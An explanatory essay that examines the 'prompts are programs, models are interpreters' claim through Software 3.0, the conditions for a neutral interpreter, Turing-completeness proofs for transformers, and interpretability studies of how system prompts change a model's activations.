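# Prompts as programs and language models as interpreters

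## Interpreters, language models and the claim that links them

A large language model is a computer system that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People who build software with them often describe the prompt, the text they supply, as a program and the model as the interpreter that runs it. Early users of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, developed this description. By 2025 it had a name, Software 3.0, and a prominent advocate in Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla.

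When an ordinary script deletes the wrong files, the programmer looks for the fault in the script, not in the Python interpreter. If a prompt is to a model what a script is to Python, then the model's behavior should be attributed almost entirely to the prompt. Whether this follows depends on what an interpreter is and what a language model is.

### What an interpreter does

An interpreter is a program that reads another program step by step and carries out its instructions. Here is a short program in the language Python, which adds a fifth to a price, as a shop might do for a sales tax of 20 per cent:

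```
price = int(input())
total = price + price // 5
print(total)
```

The first line reads a whole number typed by the user and stores it as `price`. The second line divides that number by five, rounds the result down, adds it to the price and stores the sum as `total`. The third line prints `total`. If the user types 50, the program prints 60. An input of 52 gives 62, because a fifth of 52 is 10.4, which rounds down to 10.

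The result depends on the program text, the input, the stored state and the language definition. The program text is the same three lines in every run, and the input is 50 or 52. The stored state is the set of values the interpreter keeps under `price` and `total` as it runs. Without them, the last line would have nothing to print. The language definition, which doesn't appear on the screen, is the published rules of Python that determine what each expression makes the machine do. Computer scientists call such rules the semantics of a language.

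The definition determines more of the result than a beginner notices. Python's rules put division before addition, whereas a language that worked strictly from left to right would add 50 to 50 first and print 20. If the shop is giving a refund and someone types -52, Python rounds the quotient down to -11 and the program prints -63. C drops the fraction in whole-number division, which gives -10, so the same calculation in C gives -62. Each answer is correct under its own language's definition, and a person who knows the definition can work the answer out on paper before running the program.

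Python's rules are separate from any one interpreter, so several interpreters can share them. Most people run Python on CPython, and some prefer PyPy, which is faster. Both must print -63 when they run the three lines. If PyPy printed -62, its maintainers would be at fault, not the person who wrote the lines. People who compare language models to interpreters divide blame the same way, usually without mentioning the language definition that makes this possible.

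### What a language model does

A language model's core calculation takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, called a token. In commercial systems a token is typically a short word or a fragment of a longer one, and the system handles each token as a number. Karpathy's *microgpt*, a guide to a complete model in 200 lines of Python, uses a simpler scheme in which each of the 26 lowercase letters is a token and a 27th token marks where a document begins and ends. Each document is one of about 32,000 first names.

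For each position in the text, the calculation ends in one score per token. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, a formula known as softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software around the model then draws a token at random in those proportions, which is called sampling, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. A setting called temperature divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities. In this example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the top token's probability from 0.67 to 0.87, so low temperatures make the output more repeatable and high ones make it more varied.

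How a language model turns text into scores depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. The model in *microgpt* has 4,192 of them. Karpathy puts the 2019 model GPT-2 at 1.6 billion and modern models at hundreds of billions. The weights start out random. Training takes a document, computes the probability the model gives to each token that comes next, and measures the error as the negative logarithm of that probability. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Guessing evenly among 27 tokens gives an error of about 3.3. After a thousand rounds of training, the *microgpt* model's error is about 2.37, roughly the same as guessing among eleven equally likely tokens. It then generates names such as "kamon" and "vialan" from regularities stored in its weights, though nobody wrote a rule for what a name looks like.

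For a large model, this first stage is called pretraining and uses an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. It produces a base model, which continues any text the way similar texts tend to continue. Given a question, a base model may well produce a list of further questions, because documents often contain such lists. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which uses examples of good answers and rewards for preferred outputs. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, reproduces a post in which Karpathy says that pretraining is for knowledge and the later training is for habitual behaviour. Both stages change the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use.

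The prompt, which changes from one use to the next, is all the text that the model receives before it generates, including instructions, examples, documents and earlier turns of a conversation. It often opens with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a product's developer or operator places before anything the user types. The whole prompt has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at once. The window in *microgpt* is 16 tokens, enough for a first name, while commercial models can now take in whole books. The model processes a chat like any other text. Karpathy describes a chat as an odd-looking document that the user's words begin and the model completes.

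Some parts of a language model's operation are easy to match to the three-line program. The system prompt resembles program text, and the user's message resembles input. The text in the context window serves as stored state, since the calculation carries nothing forward that it could not recompute from that text. But Python receives a program and its input through separate channels, and a customer who types a line of code where the price should go gets an error message. A language model receives instructions and data in one sequence of tokens. The language definition also has no obvious counterpart, because the effect of a sentence in a prompt depends on the weights, which nobody wrote as rules.

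Python, an ordinary interpreter, runs the 200 lines of *microgpt*. The claim at issue concerns the level above, where the text that enters the trained network would be a program and the network would be its interpreter.

### From prompt programming to Software 3.0

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) gave the practice of writing prompts an early name and made a first attempt at a method. They noted that GPT-3 users had until then shared techniques mostly on blogs and social media. Their main experiment tested translation from French to English, scored with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference version. With a prompt in the format of OpenAI's own paper and no worked examples, the larger of their two models scored 18.7. When they cut the prompt down to little more than the names of the two languages, each followed by a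 colon, the same model scored 33.3. With ten worked examples in OpenAI's format, it had scored only 27.9. They said they tested a single task because they lacked time and money. Still, the result shows why "programming" seemed a fitting word, since a small edit to the text nearly doubled the score without changing the model's weights.

They used the word with reservations, however. Natural language, they wrote, is "indeterministic" and far more complex than a programming language. They thought an exact theory of prompt programming would be comparably hard to develop to an exact physics of the observable world. They also thought a prompt works mainly by locating a task the model has already learned, whereas a program spells out a procedure for a machine to follow.

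The popular version of the claim, which Karpathy (2023) posted on Twitter on 24 January 2023, omitted such reservations: "the hottest new programming language is English". In a thread the following month, he traced the line to the GPT-3 paper, in which pairs of inputs and outputs in the prompt "programmed" the model for a task, and to later work in which the wording of a prompt also changed the model's strategy for solving a problem. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubted the idea in his reply, *The hottest new programming language is English! Or maybe not*, though he counted the tweet among the hottest and perhaps the smartest of the year. He put the number of viewers at almost four million.

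In *LLMs are compilers*, Haldar drew a different comparison from the same remark. A compiler translates a whole program into another language before the program runs. For Haldar, the programmer writes English, the model translates it into a language such as Java, and conventional tools do the rest. The difference matters for assigning blame. Once the Java exists, anyone can read it, test it and run it repeatedly without the model. An interpreter is needed for the whole run, and if the model is an interpreter, there is no intermediate text that a reader could check to see how it interpreted the instructions.

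Karpathy's own scheme goes back to *Software 2.0*, an essay he published in November 2017, before prompting was common. In that essay, Software 1.0 is code that a person writes line by line as explicit instructions. Software 2.0 is the weights of a neural network. The programmer gathers examples of the desired behaviour and chooses the rough shape of the network, and an optimisation procedure searches for weights that fit the examples. Karpathy likened the dataset to source code, training to compilation, and the finished network to the compiled program.

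Karpathy (2025) introduced Software 3.0 in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk to students and founders in San Francisco in June 2025. He said that earlier networks were like fixed-function computers, taking in an image, for example, and returning a category. But large language models are programmable, and "your prompts are now programs that program the LLM". He illustrated all three kinds of software with sentiment classification, which means sorting texts such as film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A programmer can write Python code for this, perhaps by counting approving and disapproving words, or train a network on labelled reviews. The programmer can also put a few labelled reviews into a prompt and have a general model label the next one, then change the task by changing the prompt. The talk also compared the model with an operating system, a further step that needs separate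 treatment.

Karpathy made the interpreter comparison explicit the following spring, on stage at an investors' event in San Francisco that Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) dates to 20 April. Ten days later he published a written version of the conversation, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), which says that whatever is in the context window "is your lever over the interpreter", meaning the model. Karpathy notes that a language model drafted both the summary and the cleaned transcript, and he vouched only that they contained no glaring mistakes, so the exact wording is not very reliable. The comparison is certainly his, though, because in a post on X the same day Karpathy (2026) called the model "an advanced interpreter of English".

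Both times, his example was installing software. This is usually done with a shell script, a file of commands for the shell, which is an interpreter that comes with every operating system. A script that has to work on many kinds of machine needs many conditions to handle cases such as a Mac that needs a different command or a library that is missing. The makers of OpenClaw, an AI agent, instead offered a block of plain text that the user pastes into an agent. An agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and see their output. It inspects the machine, picks suitable commands, and when one fails, reads the error message and tries something else. The summary describes the result as less precise than a script but more adaptive.

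It is a good example, partly because it compares two interpreters on the same job. It also shows how the work is divided between author and interpreter. In a shell script, the author has to foresee each kind of machine and write out the choices for it. The written instructions leave out most of those choices, which is their advantage, so the agent has to work out the right command for, say, an old version of Linux with a broken package manager. It does this using what it learned in training and what it finds on the machine.

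### Three strengths of the claim

"Prompts are programs and the model is the interpreter" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The weakest reading is that prompts now do work that code used to do. The installer is one example, and MenuGen, an app that Karpathy built to show diners pictures of the dishes on a menu, is another. It read the dish names from a photograph, sent each to an image generator and laid out the results on a web page. He later saw someone give the same photograph to Google's Gemini and ask it to draw the dishes onto the menu, which made most of his app unnecessary. These are a practitioner's anecdotes, but this reading needs little more support. It doesn't imply that a language model is an interpreter, since a note to a competent colleague can also replace a shell script without making the colleague an interpreter.

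A more interesting reading is that one fixed model plus a text yields a task. If F is the calculation the model performs, θ its weights, p the prompt and x the input, then the output is a sample from F(θ, p, x). When θ is fixed and p varies, the same network behaves as a translator, a sentiment classifier or an installer. This is what Karpathy meant by the contrast with fixed-function networks. The experiment by Reynolds and McDonell is a small piece of evidence for this reading, since only p differed between the scores of 18.7 and 33.3. It is harder to establish how wide the range of tasks is, and whether a network could in principle run whatever a text specifies.

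On the strongest reading, the prompt alone determines the resulting behaviour. The weights θ drop out, because any competent model would behave the same way given the same prompt. If this were true, anyone who disliked what a system did would edit its prompt. Testing the safety of a model without its prompt would make as little sense as testing the safety of Python, and it would be a mistake to speak of a model's own tendencies.

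Karpathy does not assert this in the 2025 talk or in the 2026 conversation, and some of what he says there counts against it. In 2025 he described language models as "stochastic simulations of people" with a psychology that emerges from training on human text. In 2026 he emphasized how unevenly they perform. When a user who wants to wash their car asks whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even a leading model may advise walking, although the user did not ask to leave the car at home. Karpathy explains such lapses by what the laboratories chose to train on, that is, by θ.

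His numbering supports the same conclusion. If a network's weights are software, as *Software 2.0* says, then the interpreter in Software 3.0 is itself a program that somebody specified with a dataset, for their own purposes. The essay already warned that such programs can "silently fail", for instance by taking on biases from their training data. A prompt that runs on those weights is therefore one of two programs that shape the result.

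A machine can be programmable without doing only what its program directs, so the middle reading does not establish the strong one, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose someone tampers with a Python interpreter so that it rounds every division up. Given an input of 52, the three-line program then prints 63. The machine is as programmable as before, since changing the lines still changes what it does. But one unit of that price came from the interpreter, and studying the three lines would not reveal it.

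### Four conditions for a neutral interpreter

The inference is justified for Python because its interpreters are neutral, or nearly so. Neutrality in this sense has four conditions, each of which helps a programmer reason about the program without having to consider the interpreter.

One condition is that the language is defined, meaning that rules independent of any particular interpreter fix what each expression makes the machine do. Without such rules, the tampered interpreter would not count as tampered, because there would be no correct answer to compare its output with. Real languages meet this condition only to a degree. The C standard, for example, leaves the behaviour of some programs undefined, and careful programmers avoid writing them. But for most programs that people write, the definition settles the result.

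Another property of an interpreter is faithful execution, which means doing what the language definition prescribes at every step and on every run. Bugs are departures from faithful execution, but randomness need not be. When a Python program calls a function that returns a random number, an interpreter that supplies one is executing the program faithfully. With a language model, the randomness usually comes from the sampling settings, which are outside the prompt, whether or not the prompt's author wanted it.

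An interpreter must also add no aims or content of its own. This condition is the easiest to misunderstand, because Python contributes plenty that the three lines do not spell out. The word `print`, for example, sets off a long chain of operations that puts characters on a screen. But the program calls `print` by name, and the manual describes what it does. A defender of the comparison can reply that a model's knowledge is just a very large library of this kind. Reynolds and McDonell came close to this when they described an instruction such as "translate French to English" as a call to functions that the prompt's author assumes the model has already learned. The reply is serious, but its success depends on whether the model contributes knowledge only when a prompt calls for it, and whether anyone can tell beforehand what a given call will return. On the second point, Karpathy himself observes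 that the leading models come without a manual.

Finally, any other conforming interpreter could take its place. CPython and PyPy are interchangeable for the price program, which is good evidence that the printed total doesn't depend on either one in particular. Karpathy made a similar point in 2025 when he said that users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model, can switch between several companies' models with a dropdown menu. This shows that the editor still works after a switch, but not that it does the same thing. An experimenter can check that by running one prompt on several models and comparing the results, which may be called the substitution test.

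For a program that involves no chance, replaceability follows from the other three conditions. If the rules fix the result, and two interpreters both follow the rules and add nothing, they must agree. Replaceability is still worth listing separately because an outsider can check it without access to either model's weights. If two models disagree on the same prompt, at least one of the other conditions has failed, though the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement doesn't prove that the conditions hold, since two models with similar training could add the same thing.

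The two weaker readings do not depend on any of the four. Prompts can replace scripts, and one model can serve for many tasks, even if the model adds much that nobody wrote down. Only the strong reading needs neutrality, and it may hold for some prompts and fail for others. A model has little to add when asked to copy out a sentence, but it has to supply almost all of the content when asked for advice about a divorce.

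## How one fixed network can carry out many different instructions

In principle, a single network with fixed weights can carry out any task a computer can, if it receives the right prompt. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* by showing that one transformer of finite size can be prompted to compute any function that a computer can compute. The transformer is the neural network design used in essentially all current large language models.

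"Computable" has an exact meaning here. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules, one or more endless tapes divided into cells, and a head on each tape that reads and writes one cell at a time. A function is computable if some Turing machine gives the right output for every input and then stops. A system that can reproduce every Turing machine is Turing-complete, or universal. In symbols, the theorem says that there is a transformer Γ such that, for every computable function φ, some prompt π satisfies

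readout(generate_Γ(π · tokenize(x))) = φ(x)

for every input x. The dot joins two texts, `tokenize` translates the input bits into Γ's tokens, and `readout` picks the answer out of the text that Γ generates. Γ comes first and stays the same for every function. The prompt depends on φ but not on x, so one prompt has to serve for inputs of any length.

This rules out shortcuts. Γ can't store all the functions, because there are infinitely many and Γ is finite. The prompt can't list the answers, because there may be infinitely many inputs. And `tokenize` and `readout` can't compute most functions themselves, because they run only long enough to pass over the text about once.

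### A machine that fits in a prompt

The obvious plan would be to write the rules of a Turing machine into the prompt and build a transformer that follows them. But Turing machines can have any number of states and tapes, while Γ has to read all its prompts in a single finite alphabet. Qiu and colleagues therefore devised a simpler machine with two tapes, A and B, whose cells hold 0 or 1. Its program is a numbered list of instructions, and it has only a few kinds:

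| Instruction | Effect on tape A (tape B has the same set) |
|---|---|
| `AL`, `AR` | move the head one cell left or right |
| `A0`, `A1` | write 0 or 1 in the current cell |
| `A?k` | if the cell holds 1, go to instruction k; otherwise continue |
| `A!k` | if the cell holds 0, go to instruction k; otherwise continue |
| `#` | halt |

Suppose the task is to flip one bit, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Blank cells also hold 0, so the machine needs a way to tell an input of 0 from an empty tape. Each input bit therefore takes up two cells: 0 becomes 10, 1 becomes 11, and 00 means blank. Six instructions are enough:

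```
0  AR     move one cell right
1  A?4    if this cell holds 1, go to instruction 4
2  A1     write 1
3  #      halt
4  A0     write 0
5  #      halt
```

The head starts on the left cell of the pair, which is always 1, then moves to the right cell, which holds the input. If the input is 0, the test in instruction 1 fails and the machine writes 1, so the tape holds 11, the code for 1. If the input is 1, the test succeeds and the machine jumps to instruction 4 and writes 0, so the tape holds 10, the code for 0.

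As a prompt for Γ, the program is twelve tokens long:

```
^ AR A? + + + @ A1 # A0 # $
```

The opening and closing marks show where the program begins and ends. Most instructions are single tokens. The jump needs more than one, because programs can be of any length and a separate token for every possible destination would make the alphabet infinite. Qiu and colleagues instead write the distance to the destination. Instruction 4 is three places after instruction 1, so the jump between them uses three plus signs and a mark that ends the count. The alphabet has 23 tokens in total.

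The input goes in after the program, in the form of a fictitious history. For an input of 0, `tokenize` produces

```
AR AR AL AL A1 = - - - - - @
```

These are the moves of an imaginary earlier program that wrote 10 onto the tape from right to left and finished with its head on the left cell. The rest is a jump five places back, which returns the machine to instruction 0. Γ then generates its own tokens one at a time. The two lines below show its output for an input of 0 and for an input of 1:

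```
AR / A1 # : 1 $
AR = + + + @ A0 # : 0 $
```

A slash records a failed test, and an equals sign followed by the jump records a successful one. After the halt, Γ writes the answer between the colon and the end mark, where `readout` finds it.

### Why the network has to write its steps down

Γ has no tape, so it works out the tape's state from the moves and writes recorded in the text so far. After the input of 0 and the first generated `AR`, the record contains three moves to the right and two to the left, so the head is one cell to the right of where it began. The only write, `A1`, happened one cell further left. The current cell therefore still holds 0, so the next token is a slash.

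A transformer can make this calculation through attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in a text. Attention produces averages, but counting moves requires a sum. Qiu and colleagues solve this by averaging two things over the first i tokens: the moves, scored +1 and −1, and a mark that occurs only at the start of the text. If the moves sum to S, the averages are S/i and 1/i. Rescaling this pair to length 1, an operation that transformers already contain, cancels the i and leaves (S, 1)/√(S² + 1). The dot product of the pairs at two positions is 1 if their sums match and less than 1 otherwise, so attention can retrieve a position with the matching sum.

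With this method, the numbers also need more digits as the text grows, because the products for different sums can become harder to distinguish from 1. The product is 0.71 for sums of 0 and 1, but 0.999999995 for sums of 100 and 101.

The construction would fail without the written record. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass through it allows only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however long the input. Each time it writes a token, the longer text goes through all the layers again. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that transformers which write out intermediate tokens, known as chain of thought, are strictly more powerful than transformers which don't. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Hahn that, without such steps, transformers can't determine whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or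 even. The comparison with an interpreter therefore applies to the model together with the loop that feeds its output back in.

This way of computing adds surprisingly little work. If a Turing machine needs t(n) steps for an input of n bits, Γ needs to write on the order of t(n) log t(n) tokens. The logarithm arises because a Turing machine may have many tapes, while Γ's machine has two. Hennie and Stearns proved in 1966 that a two-tape machine can simulate a machine with any number of tapes, slowed by a logarithmic factor. That factor is about 20 for a computation of a million steps, and it disappears if the original machine has only two tapes.

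The numbers inside Γ need on the order of log(n + t(n)) bits. Both bounds omit constants that depend on the program. For example, a long jump uses one token for every instruction it skips.

### What the proof assumes, and what later proofs relax

The main theorem treats all arithmetic in Γ as exact, and the bound on bits then shows how much precision is enough. The required precision still grows with the length of the computation, whereas a real model stores its numbers in a fixed format, often of 16 bits. The proof also uses hardmax attention, in which a position takes information only from the best match or from an equal mixture of tied matches. Real models use softmax, which gives every permitted position some weight. Finally, the proof lets the text grow without limit, but a real context window has a fixed maximum, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note. This last idealisation is acceptable because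 we call Python a general-purpose language even though the computers that run it have finite memory.

The most important assumption for the interpreter comparison is that Γ's weights are chosen by hand. Qiu and colleagues set them, without any training, so that the network would execute their instruction set. The theorem doesn't imply that training on human text would lead to such weights.

Later proofs have relaxed the idealisations about arithmetic and attention. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that a transformer with a fixed total number of bits can still simulate any Turing machine, including a universal one that reads another machine's description from the prompt. In the proof, the context window serves as a circular queue that holds the tape. The power of such a transformer then depends on how much memory the window provides, whereas earlier proofs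 had suggested that the window must grow with the running time.

Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, replaced hardmax with softmax. For arbitrary languages, they also needed to add an encoding of the distance between tokens. They trained small transformers on tasks that require non-linear arithmetic to check that networks can learn what the theory describes. Another proof, in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), combines softmax with very low precision. The precision of its attention weights grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the running time. Ignoring constants, that is about 4 for a million steps, compared with 20 for a single logarithm. However, its transformer depends on a limit on running time or memory set in advance.

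### A universal computer from an existing model

These are all proofs that suitable weights exist. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) made a claim about the already trained weights of Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001.

Schuurmans and colleagues started from a Lag system, a very simple kind of computer that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system keeps a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, appends that rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. They proved that such a system can simulate any Turing machine even if it reads only two symbols at a time. They then applied the proof to a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols, and obtained a list of 2,027 rules over 262 symbols.

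To test Gemini, the researchers put the rules into a system prompt, set the temperature to zero, fixed the random seeds, and gave the model the left-hand side of each rule in turn. After trying different wordings, they found a single system prompt with which the model returned the right answer for all 2,027 rules. These rules cover every situation that can arise in the Lag system, so the researchers concluded that Gemini with this prompt is a general-purpose computer.

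The conclusion depends on an unusual form of text generation that Schuurmans and colleagues call extended autoregressive decoding. A loop gives the model two symbols from the front of a long string, adds its answer to the far end and moves along by one. In a chatbot, the next token goes directly after the text the model has just processed. Schuurmans and colleagues present their method as a natural generalisation, though they grant that it "might seem peculiar". The method must also let the model return two symbols instead of one. Only 16 of the rules use this, but without them the string couldn't grow, so the system could never use more memory than it started with and wouldn't be universal.

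In each call, the model only finds a row in a table, and the loop does everything else. The process is so slow that moving the simulated head one cell to the right takes 980,400 calls when the string is 100 symbols long. The proof holds only if every one of those calls returns what the same call returned in the test, which is a stricter condition than getting each rule right once.

In a corollary in the same paper, Schuurmans and colleagues show that the same kind of loop can simulate any Turing machine with a 4-gram model, which is a table that gives the next word after every sequence of three. Such models are far older than transformers and would not make capable assistants. A system with a loop and unlimited memory needs very little else to be universal. Gemini differs from the 4-gram table in that its rules came from a prompt instead of being built into the weights.

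### How a prompt acts inside a trained network

Ordinary prompts change the calculation through the same mechanism, although people don't write them in a 23-token alphabet and nobody designed the weights to execute them. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the activations of the layer below. Attention lets the activations of earlier tokens affect those of later ones.

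As Kolaitis and Sengupta set it out, a layer multiplies the activations at each position by three fixed matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The score between position i and an earlier position j is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the key. Softmax, the formula that also turns a model's final scores into probabilities, converts the scores at position i into shares αᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The position then receives the mixture Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ of the values, after one more fixed matrix. A mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so influence runs only forward through the text. An instruction at the top of a prompt can affect everything below it, but nothing below can change the activations of the instruction itself.

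The three matrices are part of the weights θ and stay fixed, but the shares depend on the text. A different prompt produces different shares, so different information flows between the same positions. The feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each position separately, then receives different numbers. This happens in every layer, so a model with 80 layers has 80 opportunities to pass the effect of an instruction on to the words it concerns.

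In 2023, two groups studied how language models represent a task conveyed by worked examples in a prompt, such as words paired with their opposites. Hendel and colleagues copied a middle layer's activations at the end of such a prompt and inserted them into a run without examples. The model still tended to perform the task, and they called the inserted activations a task vector. Todd and colleagues averaged the outputs of a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, over many prompts for the same task. Adding the result, called a function vector, to the activations for an unrelated prompt had a similar effect. For simple tasks, then, a single list of numbers can replace the examples in a prompt.

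Dherin and colleagues gave another description in 2025, according to which context acts like a temporary change to the weights. The algebra is short. Let W be the matrix that comes after attention, a₀ the output of attention without the context, and a₁ its output with the context. Define

ΔW = W(a₁ − a₀)a₀ᵀ / ‖a₀‖²

Then (W + ΔW)a₀ = Wa₁, so the layer gives exactly the same result with the context as it would without the context if its weights were W + ΔW. For example, with single numbers in place of matrices, suppose the weight is 3 and the context raises the output of attention from 2 to 4. The result is 3 × 4 = 12, and a weight of 6 would give the same result from the original 2.

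The formula describes the calculation and does not show that models retrain themselves, since the stored weights stay the same and the equivalent alteration differs for each token. (A complete layer also passes its input along a bypass, which requires a further correction.) Because ΔW is calculated from W, the change a prompt brings about depends on the model's own weights. For the interpreter comparison, this means that the same prompt amounts to a different alteration in a different model.

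### How much of the network a system prompt alters

In their September 2026 preprint *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang ran 17 open models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on 100 user queries. They ran each query once without a system prompt and once with each of 20 short system prompts, then compared the activations layer by layer.

Their measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. If X and Y are tables of activations for the same tokens, without and with the system prompt, and each column has an average of zero, then

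CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where the bars denote the overall size of a matrix. A value of 1 means that the tokens stand in the same relations to one another in both tables, even if someone has rotated or rescaled the whole arrangement. Usama and Chang counted a layer as altered if its average CKA fell below 0.95. For the 14 smaller models, the average shares of altered layers were as follows:

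| Type of system prompt | Layers altered | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 50.3% | 19.5 |
| Output format | 44.5% | 14.2 |
| Subject area | 26.2% | 24.5 |
| Safety | 7.3% | 9.2 |
| Minimal | 4.9% | 9.7 |

Prompt length doesn't explain the order, since the safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts (15.0 tokens against 13.8). Among the persona prompts, those furthest from a model's usual manner had the greatest effect. The Shakespearean actor prompt altered 61.2 per cent of layers, and the kindergarten teacher prompt altered 36.2 per cent.

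The differences between models were at least as large. Averaged over all 20 prompts, the share of layers altered ran from 3.6 per cent in the smallest Qwen model to 68.8 per cent in OLMo-2-7B. Persona prompts altered 81.5 per cent of the layers in the 70-billion-weight Llama and 33.0 per cent in a Qwen of almost the same size. The same prompts evidently caused quite different internal changes in different networks. This doesn't by itself disprove the strong reading, because CPython and PyPy also work differently internally and still compute the same total, but it gives no reason to expect different models to produce the same output.

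Usama and Chang tested whether the altered layers matter for behaviour by replacing the activations in the five most altered layers with those from the run without a system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the output more than doing the same to the five least altered layers. The evidence is narrow because it comes from ten coding queries per model and a rough count of lines that look like code.

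A prompt can affect a model even when few layers count as altered. Usama and Chang also trained a simple classifier to identify the type of system prompt from the change in activations. In the 14 smaller models, it was right 97.8 per cent of the time on average and never below 85 per cent in any layer, compared with 21 per cent for guessing. Information about the prompt was present even where CKA stayed close to 1. CKA is also insensitive to small changes by design, because it falls with the square of the disturbance, so a change half as large lowers it only a quarter as much. Yet a small change in the right place may be enough to turn an answer into a refusal.

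The cut-off of 0.95 is a choice, although other cut-offs between 0.90 and 0.99 ranked the models in almost the same order. Usama and Chang say it is about 300 standard deviations below the similarity that identical prompts produce, but by their own figures, an average of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, it is about 16 below, which is still ample. CKA doesn't show which features changed, and the study covered one pass over the prompt and query, not the generation of an answer. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, with papers dating from 2023 to early 2025, and even the largest model is small compared with a leading commercial system.

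In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the instructions themselves from the activations of a more recent model, Qwen3.5-9B. They trained an add-on that takes middle-layer activations from the last 128 tokens of a response and lists the instructions in the original prompt. It recovered 76.7 per cent of them on average, and only 2 per cent of the items it listed had no support. It recovered 97.7 per cent for simple requests and 76.1 per cent for prompts with several constraints on role, style and format.

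Some of this comes from the response itself, which often makes the request obvious. GPT-5.5 recovered 59.0 per cent of the instructions from the text of the response alone. PRISM's recovery rate fell to 53.8 per cent when Gressel and colleagues prevented the response tokens from drawing on the prompt while they recorded the activations. The drop suggests that a model carries instructions forward from the prompt as it writes.

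But an instruction can be present in a language model's activations without determining the output, whereas a Python interpreter executes any line that control reaches. The lists used as the standard contain what each prompt asked for, whether or not the model complied. On a set of 1,500 harmful requests, none of which the model fulfilled, PRISM still recovered 61.5 per cent of the harmful instructions.

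### Specifying a procedure or locating one

The twelve tokens of the bit-flip prompt specify the entire procedure that Γ follows to flip bits, and the network contributes only the ability to follow instructions. On a rival account, an ordinary prompt works more like an address, locating a procedure that the weights already contain.

Reynolds and McDonell argued for the second account in 2021, against the widespread view that GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt. They pointed out that a handful of translated sentences can't teach anyone French, so the vocabulary and grammar have to come from the weights, and the examples only indicate which task to perform. In their experiment, examples were unnecessary and sometimes harmful. With a bare prompt of two language names and colons, the larger model scored 33.3 without any example, 27.6 with one and 33.4 with ten. From the outputs,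 Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the model had treated the single example as part of a continuing story and carried some of its meaning into the translation. This supports their argument, because an example that taught the task ought to help, whereas one that only indicates the task could well mislead the model.

In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2023) develops the idea by describing the model as a database of programs. In the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", he treats "rewrite this in the style of" as the key to a stored program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem as its inputs. The database is continuous, so a slightly different wording leads to a neighbouring program that behaves slightly differently. This would explain why people have to try several versions of a prompt. Chollet argues that if a model simply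 understood the request, it wouldn't matter whether the prompt said "rewrite" or "rephrase", since both convey the same task. He offers no experiment and calls the picture only a mental model, one of several worth having.

Later findings fit the locating account well. The words "Shakespearean actor" altered more than half the layers in the average model, yet two words can't contain a description of Elizabethan English. A function vector can make a model produce opposites without containing a dictionary of them. Picking one program out of a million takes about 20 bits, and a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey nearly 17, so two words are enough to find a stored program, though far too few to write one. Bayesian accounts of prompting express this idea mathematically by treating a prompt as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing.

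The best evidence for specification in a trained model comes from Schuurmans and colleagues. Gemini is very unlikely to have seen their 2,027 rules in training, because they derived the list themselves and then encoded its symbols as arbitrary pairs of tokens. The right answers had to come from the text of the prompt. The locating account is right that the prompt located a task the model had already learned, which was finding a row in a table. But this is still specification, because a model that has learned to follow a written table can follow one with any content, and that content comes from the prompt rather than from training.

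The two accounts are compatible, since most prompts both spell out steps and point to things the model has already learned. The installation instructions for OpenClaw, for example, specify the order of steps but leave the agent to find the right command for each. The more of the procedure a prompt spells out, the more plausible it is to treat the prompt as the complete program. The text of a fully specified prompt accounts for most of the result, provided that the model carries out the steps without error. If a prompt only points to something learned, two models that have learned different things may respond to it differently.

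### Why a universal network need not be neutral

A transformer's ability to run any program doesn't show that a language model is a general-purpose interpreter with no character of its own. Γ satisfies all four conditions of neutrality: its 23-token language has exact rules, Γ follows them at every step, it adds nothing, and any other network with the same rules could replace it. But Γ satisfies them because Qiu and colleagues built it that way, not because a network that can run any program has to.

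A network can be universal and still have a strong tendency that no prompt asked for. Suppose an engineer builds a second transformer that agrees with Γ on every text that opens with the start mark and responds to all other texts by recommending a brand of toothpaste. It is exactly as universal as Γ, because the theorem covers only the prompts that the proof constructs, which all open with the start mark. But anyone who wrote to it in ordinary English would get a toothpaste recommendation, whatever they asked.

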